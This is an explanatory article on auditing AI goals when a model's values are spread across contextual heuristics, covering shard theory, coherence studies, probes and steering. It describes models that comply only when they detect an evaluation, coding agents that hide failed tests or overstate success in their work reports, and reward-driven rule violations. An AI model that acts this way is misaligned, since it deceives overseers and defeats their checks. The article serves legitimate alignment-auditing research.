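# How to audit an AI system's goals when its values are spread across many contextual heuristics

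## What goal-level auditing looks for, and what changes without a single goal

Goal-level auditing means investigating what an AI system aims at or is disposed to bring about. Auditors use evidence from the system's behavior, its internal computations and the data that shaped it. The practice is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most such auditing today deals with large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on a very large amount of writing. Companies then train them further to answer questions or carry out work on a computer.

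The more common name is "alignment audit", which people use in different senses. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the company's pre-release audit of its model Claude Opus 4 as a systematic look at the model's propensities, including hidden goals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) refers to hidden or unintended behaviors. Marks and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2025, used it more narrowly. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they meant an investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden misaligned objectives. That definition presupposes an objective, meaning a single criterion that would explain the model's choices across contexts. If there isn't one, the auditor needs to look for something else.

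An audit differs from an ordinary test mostly in that auditors try to find out why the model acted as it did. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated jobs and searched for harmful conduct. When they found some, they tried to establish whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or had understood the conflict with its operator and pursued its own goal anyway. The two call for different safeguards. They also asked whether the model would act the same way outside the audit, since a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

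### Why good behavior on ordinary inputs does not settle the matter

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, using simple video games. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and the training process strengthens whatever led to reward. In the game CoinRun, the agent earned reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

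On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" call for the same moves, so no one could have used scores from those levels to tell which goal the agent had learned. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result, but this fix requires knowing which two goals to separate, and an auditor often doesn't. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to seek a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the reward favored color over shape.

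*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the difficulty. Let E be a finite test procedure, θ a hypothesis about what the system aims at, and P_θ the distribution of test results the system would produce under E if θ were true. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under E when P_θ = P_θ′, and a hypothesis is verifiable under E only if no rival yields the same distribution. Two systems that produce the same distribution under E may still differ by any amount outside it.

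The problem gets worse if the system can detect signs that it is being tested, because it can then comply whenever those signs are present. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt announced an evaluation but not when the prompt only implied one. This proves that such models can exist, though it doesn't show how common they are. A failed test still reveals a real fault, but passing every test we tried doesn't establish that the system aims at the right thing.

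A difference between two models can go unnoticed simply because it is rare, even if neither model behaves differently when tested. Suppose two models differ in one session out of 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 sessions will miss the difference about nine times in ten, and the rare session may be the one in which the model has access to something valuable.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network whose behavior was messier than pursuing a wrong goal in place of the right one. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues gathered about 5,000 mazes in which the route forks between the two, and tried to predict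 the network's choice from three distances.

They predicted it correctly 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". That gain leaves much unexplained, but it is evidence that the layout of the maze helps determine which goal the system pursues. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path. A system whose only goal was to reach the cheese would have no use for the straight-line distance, since it has to follow the path. Seeing the cheese nearby apparently strengthened the system's tendency to go toward it.

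### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is the clearest general statement of this view of values as fragmented. It began as a theory of human values. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells its standard example, a baby who likes juice.

The baby happens to grab a juice pouch and sip, and the taste of sugar sets off a reward signal in the brain. Learning then strengthens the computations that had just led to the sip, such as "if there is a pouch in front of me, reach for it", making them more likely to run the next time the baby is in a similar state. Later, when the baby has some mental model of the room, turning around to get a pouch that is out of sight can lead to the same reward, and learning strengthens the computations behind that action too. Over time the baby develops a bundle of such computations, all steering toward juice. Pope and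 Turner call the bundle a shard. In an encyclopedia entry on the theory, Udell and Noosphere89 define shards as contextually activated computations that steer behavior, in biological and artificial networks alike. A more neutral term for each part is a contextual heuristic, meaning a learned rule or computation that influences choices only when features of the context activate it.

The reward strengthened a computation about juice pouches because that computation was running at the time. There may have been no computation like "seek reward" to strengthen. The signal that trains a system can therefore differ from anything the system goes on to pursue, so an auditor cannot look up the training objective and report it as the goal. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Pope made the same point about the language model GPT-4, saying that its training minimized prediction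 errors but that minimizing them is not the model's goal.

The other consequence is that shards stay tied to the circumstances in which they formed. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Berkeley research center where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a "friendship-shard". A friend's smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. The person comes to want to spend time with the friend, and this desire influences them when the friend is nearby.

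A circuit's context is the set of signals that reach it from the rest of the network, because it has no direct access to the outside situation. A pouch behind the baby's back can activate the juice-shard if the baby remembers that it is there, and a pouch in plain view may not if the baby mistakes it for something else. For a language model, the context is the internal state produced by the prompt and the model's own earlier output, including anything the model has inferred about who is watching. An auditor can therefore reproduce the outside situation of a past failure, including every file, without reproducing the context.

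Pope argues in the AXRP interview that shard theory's account of how babies learn also applies to language models, because the two learn in much the same way. On this view, the brain mostly learns by predicting what it will sense next, with a smaller amount of reward learning on top, and developers train language models in a similar way. Many people are unconvinced. One objection is that twin studies find many human traits and attitudes to be substantially heritable, which doesn't fit well with a theory that values come from experience and a few crude reward circuits. Another is that shard theory came without a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network.

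Another objection applies more directly to AI. As developers train a system on a wider range of tasks, fewer crude rules of thumb will earn reward on all of them, so training may come to favor systems that pursue something close to the reward itself. Fragmentation, in which many contextual heuristics rather than a single objective explain a model's choices, would then be temporary. The maze network is decent evidence that fragmentation can occur, but it has only 3.5 million parameters and operates in simple mazes containing cheese. Language models complicate the question further because they can enact personas, or characters that bundle many dispositions together. There is also separate disagreement about whether fragmentation would be good for alignment.

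### A small model of weighted dispositions

A little notation makes the difference between one goal and many easier to pin down. Call any stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions a disposition. Suppose that a system in context *x* scores each available option *a* like this:

score(*a*, *x*) = Σᵢ gᵢ(*x*) · sᵢ(*a*)

Here sᵢ(*a*) is how strongly disposition *i* favors option *a*, gᵢ(*x*) is how active that disposition is in context *x*, and the sum runs over all dispositions. The system takes the option with the highest score. An option includes its expected result, so "turn left and get the cheese" and "turn left and hit a wall" are different options.

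A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for a developer, might have to choose between disclosing a failed test and hiding it. In a simple model, the agent has two dispositions, one toward accurate reporting and one toward looking finished. Accurate reporting favors disclosure with strength 1 and hiding with strength 0, and looking finished does the reverse. The score for disclosure is then the weight on accurate reporting, and the score for hiding is the weight on looking finished. If those weights are 0.9 and 0.2 in a short chat, the agent discloses the failure. If they are 0.4 and 0.7 at the end of a long task, it hides the failure, even though each disposition still favors the same action as before.

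A single objective is the special case in which the weights don't change with context. If gᵢ(*x*) equals some constant wᵢ in every context, the formula reduces to U(*a*) = Σᵢ wᵢ · sᵢ(*a*), and the system ranks any two options the same way everywhere. (Multiplying all the weights by a common positive factor, even one that differs between contexts, also leaves the ranking unchanged.) A single-objective system will still do different things in different places, because different options are open to it. For example, an agent that wants only cheese turns left in one maze and right in the next. Varied behavior alone therefore doesn't show that a system's goals are fragmented. Auditors look for reversals, in which the system prefers one result to another in one context but has the opposite preference in a second.

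A real network may not add up its dispositions as this model does. Even if it does, an auditor cannot recover the separate terms from choices alone, because doubling every gᵢ and halving every sᵢ leaves the scores unchanged. Mixing the dispositions in more complex ways can also preserve the scores, so quite different lists of dispositions may fit the same record of behavior.

A single U can also fit anything the agent does if the options are described finely enough ("disclose in a chat", "hide at the end of a long task"). Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a version of this problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They see no general way to tell a goal from a more finely specified one, such as winning a match from winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, only a measure of how well some formal model fits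 it. An auditor can accept much of this and still test whether a description with one goal or one with many better predicts choices that nobody used in writing the descriptions.

### Tools for looking inside

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also read or change its internals. They read activations, which are the numbers the network computes at each stage as it processes an input. Mini and colleagues examined a stage of the maze network that has 32,768 activations arranged in 128 grids, and found that 11 of the grids tracked where the cheese was.

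A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property, such as whether the statement the model is writing is true. The common linear version computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it to a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A probe is also limited to the property that researchers chose to test for. *Spilling the Beans* points out that a linear probe can address whether a model has a misaligned objective, but not what that objective is.

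Steering tests whether a model uses a representation. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations and watch how its behavior changes. Sheshadri and colleagues compute the direction from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as an honest and a dishonest response, by subtracting the activations for one from those for the other. An even cruder edit worked on the maze network. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one cheese-tracking grid to a large positive value, the network often headed for the matching spot in the maze as if the cheese were there. Some spots were much harder to steer it to than others.

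A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognizable things, such as a topic or a tone, so the method can suggest hypotheses that nobody had in advance. Probes and sparse autoencoders offer a way to estimate gᵢ(*x*), the weight in the formula for how active a disposition is, before the disposition shows in behavior. Auditors use steering to change this weight and find out what the disposition favors.

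### Three things an audit could target

The example of a coding agent that is honest in chat but conceals failed tests in long tasks is simplified, but real agents do misreport their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 work reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of cases, in which the agent admitted the fault after users challenged it, overstated success was by far the most common fault. Serious cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which draws partly on the same public collection of sessions, counted only flagrant or consequential overselling and found it in 1.8% of sessions.

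Training could plausibly produce such habits. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that when reward for finishing a task conflicts with the rules for carrying it out, violations that earn reward can become frequent even if only a minority of training tasks contain such conflicts. The clean split between chat and long tasks is less certain. *Why do models task game* found that models that cheat more in long tasks also tend to make up more answers in single-turn chat, for example about a command-line tool that does not exist. A general habit of bluffing could explain this, but so could differences in developers' priorities. It is also unclear how much of the cheating reflects intent to deceive and how much comes from a heuristic that happens to deceive.

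An auditor could examine this agent's **aggregate values**, such as how honest it is overall. The auditor might average the agent's weights across contexts, or look for an aggregate value direction, which is a direction in the activations meant to represent honesty wherever it comes up. The result depends heavily on the mix of contexts. If 95% of the agent's use is short chats and 5% is long tasks, the weights given earlier average 0.875 for accurate reporting and 0.225 for looking finished. The agent would count as honest by that measure, even though it hides every failed test at the end of a long task.

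Another target is **behavior across many contexts**, which the auditor can study without having to make claims about values. The auditor runs the agent on short and long tasks, with early or late failures and with or without a human reviewer, and compares each report with the logs. This shows where the agent conceals failures and where it doesn't. How useful the results are depends on behavioral coverage, the share of relevant contexts tested under a stated way of generating them. An auditor who never lets a task run past twenty minutes may miss concealment that occurs only in longer tasks.

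The most ambitious target is **the dispositions likely to prevail in novel, high-stakes situations**. For example, the agent might be moving a hospital's patient records to a new system over several days, unattended, when a check fails an hour before the deadline. Nobody has tested that case or would want to run it for real. The auditor would have to estimate which disposition will have more weight, using what is known about the features that activate each one, how training strengthened it, and whether the agent still reports accurately when steering is applied against accurate reporting. An average over past contexts may be a poor guide, and so may a long list of passed tests if none of them resembled this case.

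## Testing whether a model has one goal or many

Before picking a target, an auditor needs some idea of whether the model has a single objective. Researchers have published several tests that bear on this, most of which measure coherence, the degree to which a model's choices fit one consistent ordering of outcomes. Each study uses its own measure, though, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

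### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

The most common test makes a model choose one outcome from each of many pairs and checks whether a single ranking can account for the choices. A utility function is such a ranking with a number attached to each outcome. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) applied an influential version of this test to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

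The researchers used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each prompt, they gave the model two of these and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also asked each question with the order swapped and pooled the answers, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as indifferent.

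The pooled answers give a probability that the model chooses one outcome over another. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted what statisticians call a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome *o* as a bell curve with mean μ(*o*) and variance σ²(*o*). The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a parrot has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The denominator is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. Fitting means finding the means and variances that best match the observed choices. If the preferences are coherent, the fitted numbers should also predict comparisons that the researchers left out of the fit.

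These predictions got steadily more accurate as models got larger. Larger models were also more decisive and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, since 2 of the 8 possible patterns are cycles, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, with better results on larger models.

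This is good evidence that capable models don't answer such questions at random, but much weaker evidence that they have a single goal. In the formula for weighted dispositions, the ranking can change only if the weights gᵢ(*x*) change, and Mazeika and colleagues asked all their questions in nearly the same one-line prompt. A coding agent that has one set of weights in short chats and another at the end of long tasks could easily pass this test, because every question resembles a short chat. The wording of the options alters the context a little, so the test might detect dispositions that depend on subject matter, but it has almost no chance of detecting ones that depend on the length of a task, the tools available or who is watching.

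### Turning one property up and down

Philosophers make the related objection that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. A harder test is whether the preferences carry over to new versions of the same outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, June 2026) presents such a test. It argues that a model that prefers A to B should, with rare exceptions, also prefer an improved A to B.

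They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turn each one into a "ladder" of seven steps, with the original outcome in the middle, three less desirable versions below it and three more desirable ones above. Only one property, such as how well a generator works, should change along the ladder. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check the ladders and kept 100 of the 146, dropping those where the order was unclear or another property also seemed to change.

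The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, asking about each pair 20 times and reversing the order half the time. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. They tested 16 configurations, several of which were the same model with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) switched off and on. The models included three sizes of GPT-5.4 (all March 2026 versions), Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-4.5, Nemotron 3 Super and some smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

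The main measure is strict monotonicity, which requires that the win rate never fall as the ladder statement improves. For example, a model passes if its win rates from the worst step to the best are 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.85. It would fail if the fifth rate were 0.45, even though that is a drop of only one answer in twenty from the fourth step.

On average, 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% for a GLM-4.5 checkpoint trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. A less strict test found a statistically significant upward trend over the whole ladder in 77.2% of cases. The models were therefore responding to the property, but their curves often dipped somewhere. They could also identify the intended order, choosing the better of two steps from the same ladder 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly.

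The 59.5% figure is less bad than it sounds, because a curve has six steps up and a single slip is enough to fail it. If each step independently went the right way or stayed level 91.7% of the time, 59.5% of curves would pass (0.917⁶ ≈ 0.595). The measure is also too lenient on flat curves, which count as passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves, and with reasoning on it had both the highest strict monotonicity and the lowest share of significant trends (58.0%). A flat curve may be sensible if the comparison statement matters far more than anything on the ladder, but it may also mean that the model is ignoring the improvements.

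Results differed a lot between kinds of value. With reasoning off, the average was 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. With reasoning on, the averages were 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreement about religion and freedom in their training text. That would fit fragmentation, because the model would have learned different dispositions from different bodies of text. But the final set contains only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species, so this evidence is tentative.

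The GPT-5.4 family allows the cleanest comparison of size and reasoning:

| GPT-5.4 version | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Significant trend, reasoning off | Significant trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity at every size, but significant trends also became less common, so flatter curves probably account for some of the gain. The largest model did worse than the middle one both with and without reasoning. But for GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered strict monotonicity from 79.5% to 70.7%.

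### Choices the model has to act on

In both of these tests, nothing happens after the model answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., August 2026) instead made models carry out what they chose. It tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions, mostly real ones from Quora, and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two jobs from GDPval, a collection of occupational tasks, and began work.

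Their measure of coherence was the share of triples that form a cycle. On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to have fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences. These results agree with those of *Utility Engineering* and come from more realistic material.

One complication is position bias, a tendency to favor an option because it comes first or second. This bias was sometimes very large. On the GDPval jobs, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option by odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and counted cycles from the raw choices, so a model with a bias this strong produces cycles regardless of its preferences among the jobs. When they excluded the models with strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened slightly to −0.60, and the one for GDPval weakened to −0.25, which is not statistically significant.

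The argument for preferring the unfiltered results is that a preference cycle is incoherent whatever caused it. That is fair, but an auditor needs to know the cause. "Pick the first option" may well be a contextual heuristic, but it doesn't show what the model would try to bring about. The capability trend looks fairly solid for the questions but unproven for the jobs.

A third experiment offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference isn't the kind of reversal that would point to fragmentation, because ten lines of sorting and ten metaphors are different results.

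### Why the results disagree

Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. found that coherence rises with capability, but Ajayi et al. did not. This is partly because their measures count different failures. If a win rate falls from 0.90 to 0.85 as the ladder statement improves, the curve counts as a failure, but the preferences don't form a cycle because the model still prefers the ladder statement at both steps.

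The outcomes also differ in how far apart they are in value to the model. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list will usually be far apart, and small disturbances from the wording won't change their order. Neighboring steps on a ladder are close together, so the same disturbances can change their order. A model that ranks outcomes reliably when they are far apart but unreliably when they are close would have few cycles and many broken ladders.

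The two studies that found a trend also compared weak models with strong ones, whereas the ladder study's evidence about size comes mainly from three versions of GPT-5.4. Coherence might rise steeply among weak models and then level off, which could explain the different results. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of the ladder curves and GPT-5.4 with reasoning passed 58.6%, which is some evidence against the idea that scale alone brings coherent values.

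The most plausible reading is that capable models rank outcomes fairly consistently at a broad level within a given question format, but that their finer distinctions are unreliable. None of the three studies compared how a model ranks the same outcomes in a chat and in the middle of a long task, which is the comparison an auditor would most want.

### Random variation and fragmentation

A model may also act inconsistently because of chance, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

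Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers across repeated attempts at the same task. The score for a set of tasks is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

Two coding agents can both fail an average of one in five software tests but differ in error-incoherence. One always fails the same test and always passes the other four, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 20% chance of failing each test. For a test that an agent passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.8, that is 0.20 = 0.04 + 0.16. Most of the second agent's error is therefore due to chance, and its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8.

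The experiments date from summer 2025 and covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Tasks included science questions, general knowledge, coding problems and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even across attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but made less consistent errors. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but, in a noisy trend, less consistent errors on the hardest ones.

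Hägele and colleagues took this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Some critics of the paper objected to the word "incoherence" because the measure ignores how often the model is wrong. A model that almost never fails scores near 1 if its rare failures are random, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. Others pointed out that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks ability, not because it is pursuing a wrong goal.

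Critics also thought the paper's summary overstated the effect of size, because in many comparisons larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. Another objection is that the questions may explain the result about length. A long argument may be able to support more wrong answers to some questions than a short one can, and longer reasoning would then go with more scattered errors whatever model was answering. Hägele and colleagues have since adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence" and described its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They also acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

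This measure has another problem as a test for fragmentation. Suppose two coding agents each face 100 failed tests in short chats and 100 at the end of long tasks. The "switching" agent discloses every failure in the chats and none in the long tasks, while the "erratic" agent discloses half in each. Both disclose 100 of 200 failures, even though only the switching agent behaves differently in the two settings.

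| | Switching agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in short chats | 100% | 50% |
| Disclosure at the end of long tasks | 0% | 50% |
| Average variance within a context | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variance between contexts | 0.25 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.5 |

Both agents have a total variance of 0.25. The erratic agent's variance comes from unpredictable behavior within each context, while the switching agent's comes from following different priorities in different contexts, which is fragmentation. The switching agent always behaves the same way in a given context, so its error-incoherence is 0, the score that Hägele and colleagues associate with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective.

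An auditor can separate the two by running the model many times in each context and then comparing contexts. Averaging also helps, because Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a task makes errors more consistent, but it would not change what the switching agent does at the end of a long task. Rerunning a test that an agent has passed in a chat therefore doesn't protect against this kind of failure.

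Randomness and fragmentation may be hard to distinguish in long tasks. A model's earlier output is part of its context, so a random choice of words early on could activate a different disposition an hour later. Some of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues measured in long runs might be fragmentation set off by chance, but their experiments can't show how much.

### Whether measured preferences drive behavior

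All of this matters less if the preferences have little to do with what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which would be alarming if it guided the model's actions. They have some evidence that utilities carry over to other answers. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these questions were still about preferences, so the answers don't show whether the utilities guide what the model does.

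In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer, using DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Utilities fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so by this measure the preferences were very coherent. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

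The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The models could do better, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, and the appeal had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays made no difference.

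This means an auditor can't infer a motive from a tidy ranking. The rankings might still affect behavior in ways that a test of effort doesn't detect. Developers train models to do good work whether or not anyone offers them something, so a ranking that has no effect on the quality of an essay might still affect which of two actions an agent takes. Zhou and Ackerman also found that models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful than when the competition named no outcome, so consequences can matter in some cases. A reluctance triggered by mentions of harm in the prompt would explain this, and an auditor who fits a smooth utility scale could easily miss that kind of contextual heuristic.

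The way researchers ask about a model's values also affects the answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared stated preferences (which of two values a model ranks higher in the abstract) with revealed ones (what it chooses in a concrete dilemma). They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When models had to pick a side in both settings, Llama 3.1 405B's stated and revealed rankings correlated at only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" in the abstract comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation close to zero or below for many models, because they so rarely picked a side.

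Forced choice can thus make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. But answering "Depends" isn't the same as being indifferent, since a fragmented model's preferences might vary with context. An auditor should ask what the choice depends on, then vary that factor to test the answer. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its standing instructions, the model's choices often still didn't match the ranking, and sometimes matched it less than before.

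*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) comes closer to the test an auditor needs. Models played three games in which private gain conflicts with the good of the group or the environment. Preferences inferred from 15 standard tests, mostly from behavioral economics, didn't consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to their play in one game had some predictive value in the others. This suggests that something carries over between strategic situations even when it doesn't carry over from questionnaires.

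Abels and colleagues also estimate what an agent values separately from how well it decides, including how far ahead it plans and how often it chooses at random. This can prevent an auditor from wrongly concluding that the agent's values are fragmented. For example, an agent that looks only one step ahead might share generously in a game where sharing brings immediate benefits and hoard in a game where the benefits come later. Its values would seem to have changed, when the only change was in how much of the outcome it could foresee. Inferring a reward function from behavior raises the same difficulty.

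### When to treat a model as fragmented

The most informative test is whether the model's ranking of outcomes in one context predicts its choices in another. The auditor picks outcomes that can occur in both contexts, such as a client getting an accurate report or a flattering one. In each context, the auditor presents each choice many times, varying the order and wording and allowing a neutral answer. The auditor then fits one ranking per context and tests each ranking on choices from both contexts that were not used in the fitting.

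Suppose a ranking fitted to short chats predicts 94% of held-out choices in chats but only 60% at the end of long tasks. A ranking fitted to long tasks predicts 92% of choices there, and the model gives the same answer 95% of the time when a choice is repeated. Chance can't explain the drop to 60%, since the model is stable and predictable in both settings. The auditor should treat this model as fragmented. If the ranking from chats had predicted 90% of the choices in long tasks, one ranking would do almost as well as two, and a single objective would be a reasonable working assumption for those contexts.

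Other patterns call for other readings:

| What the auditor finds | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Answers differ between runs in the same context | Random variation or a weak preference |
| Reversals disappear after averaging over the order of the options | Position bias |
| Reversals disappear when the model can answer "equal" | No firm preference |
| Reversals occur only where the model misjudges the consequences | Limited planning or knowledge |
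| Choices are stable, and one ranking predicts them in every context | A single objective, as far as the testing went |
| Choices are stable, and the model ranks the same results differently in different contexts | Fragmentation |

Two further checks would strengthen the last reading. First, the auditor should be able to name the feature that seems to cause the reversal, such as task length, and use it to predict choices in new contexts. Otherwise the two rankings may only describe past data in detail. Second, the reversal should also appear when the model is doing the work, because Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities had little to do with performance.

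None of these studies ran the whole test. They show that capable models have a stable broad ranking within one question format, but that this ranking often carries over poorly to dilemmas, games and real tasks. It therefore makes sense to treat a language model as fragmented until a ranking from one context has predicted its choices in several others. An auditor who wrongly assumes fragmentation will run some unnecessary tests, while one who wrongly assumes a single goal may rely on the model's behavior in short chats to predict what it will do unattended at the end of a long job.

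## Auditing aggregate values

An auditor may want a short summary of what a model values overall, such as "honest, but too eager to please". To get one, the auditor can look for a pattern of activations in the network that is associated with a trait, or work out which values would best explain the model's choices.

A summary like this can be useful even if the model is fragmented. A coding agent might have separate heuristics for hiding failed tests, inventing citations and flattering its user that all draw on one internal representation of deceit. An auditor who found that representation could monitor all three at once. There is decent evidence that language models share representations in this way. But the summary is still an average, so it can hide dishonesty in particular contexts, as with the earlier coding agent that counts as honest overall.

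### How to extract a direction and check it

Suppose an auditor wants an aggregate value direction for dishonesty in a coding agent. The usual recipe is a difference of means. The auditor collects honest and dishonest reports on the same tasks, runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer (one of the network's successive stages of processing). Averaging over the words in a report gives a single list of numbers, *h*. The direction is then

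*v* = (average *h* over dishonest reports) − (average *h* over honest reports)

If the model had only two activations, and they averaged (3, 5) on dishonest reports and (1, 5) on honest ones, *v* would be the difference, (2, 0). The second activation might track the programming language, which cancels out because both groups cover the same tasks. But if the dishonest reports all came from long tasks and the honest ones from short tasks, *v* would partly measure task length.

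The auditor then tests the direction on held-out reports, scoring each by how far its activations lie along *v*. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random dishonest report scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

As with any probe, a high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the direction. The auditor checks this by steering, which replaces *h* with *h* + α·*v̂*, where *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength. A positive α should make the reports less honest, and a negative α should make them more honest. If steering only changes the tone or garbles the text, the direction probably represents something else.

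Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates this method. The researchers supply a trait's name and description, and the system writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then subtracts the average activations for the opposite from those for the trait to get a vector. They worked mainly on "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), using two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering with each vector produced the matching behavior.

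The vectors also gave some warning of a trait before it appeared in an answer. The researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the activations before the model began its answer. The "evil" vector was more active when an evil answer was about to follow. An auditor would hope for similar warning from an estimate of gᵢ(*x*), the weight of a disposition in a given context.

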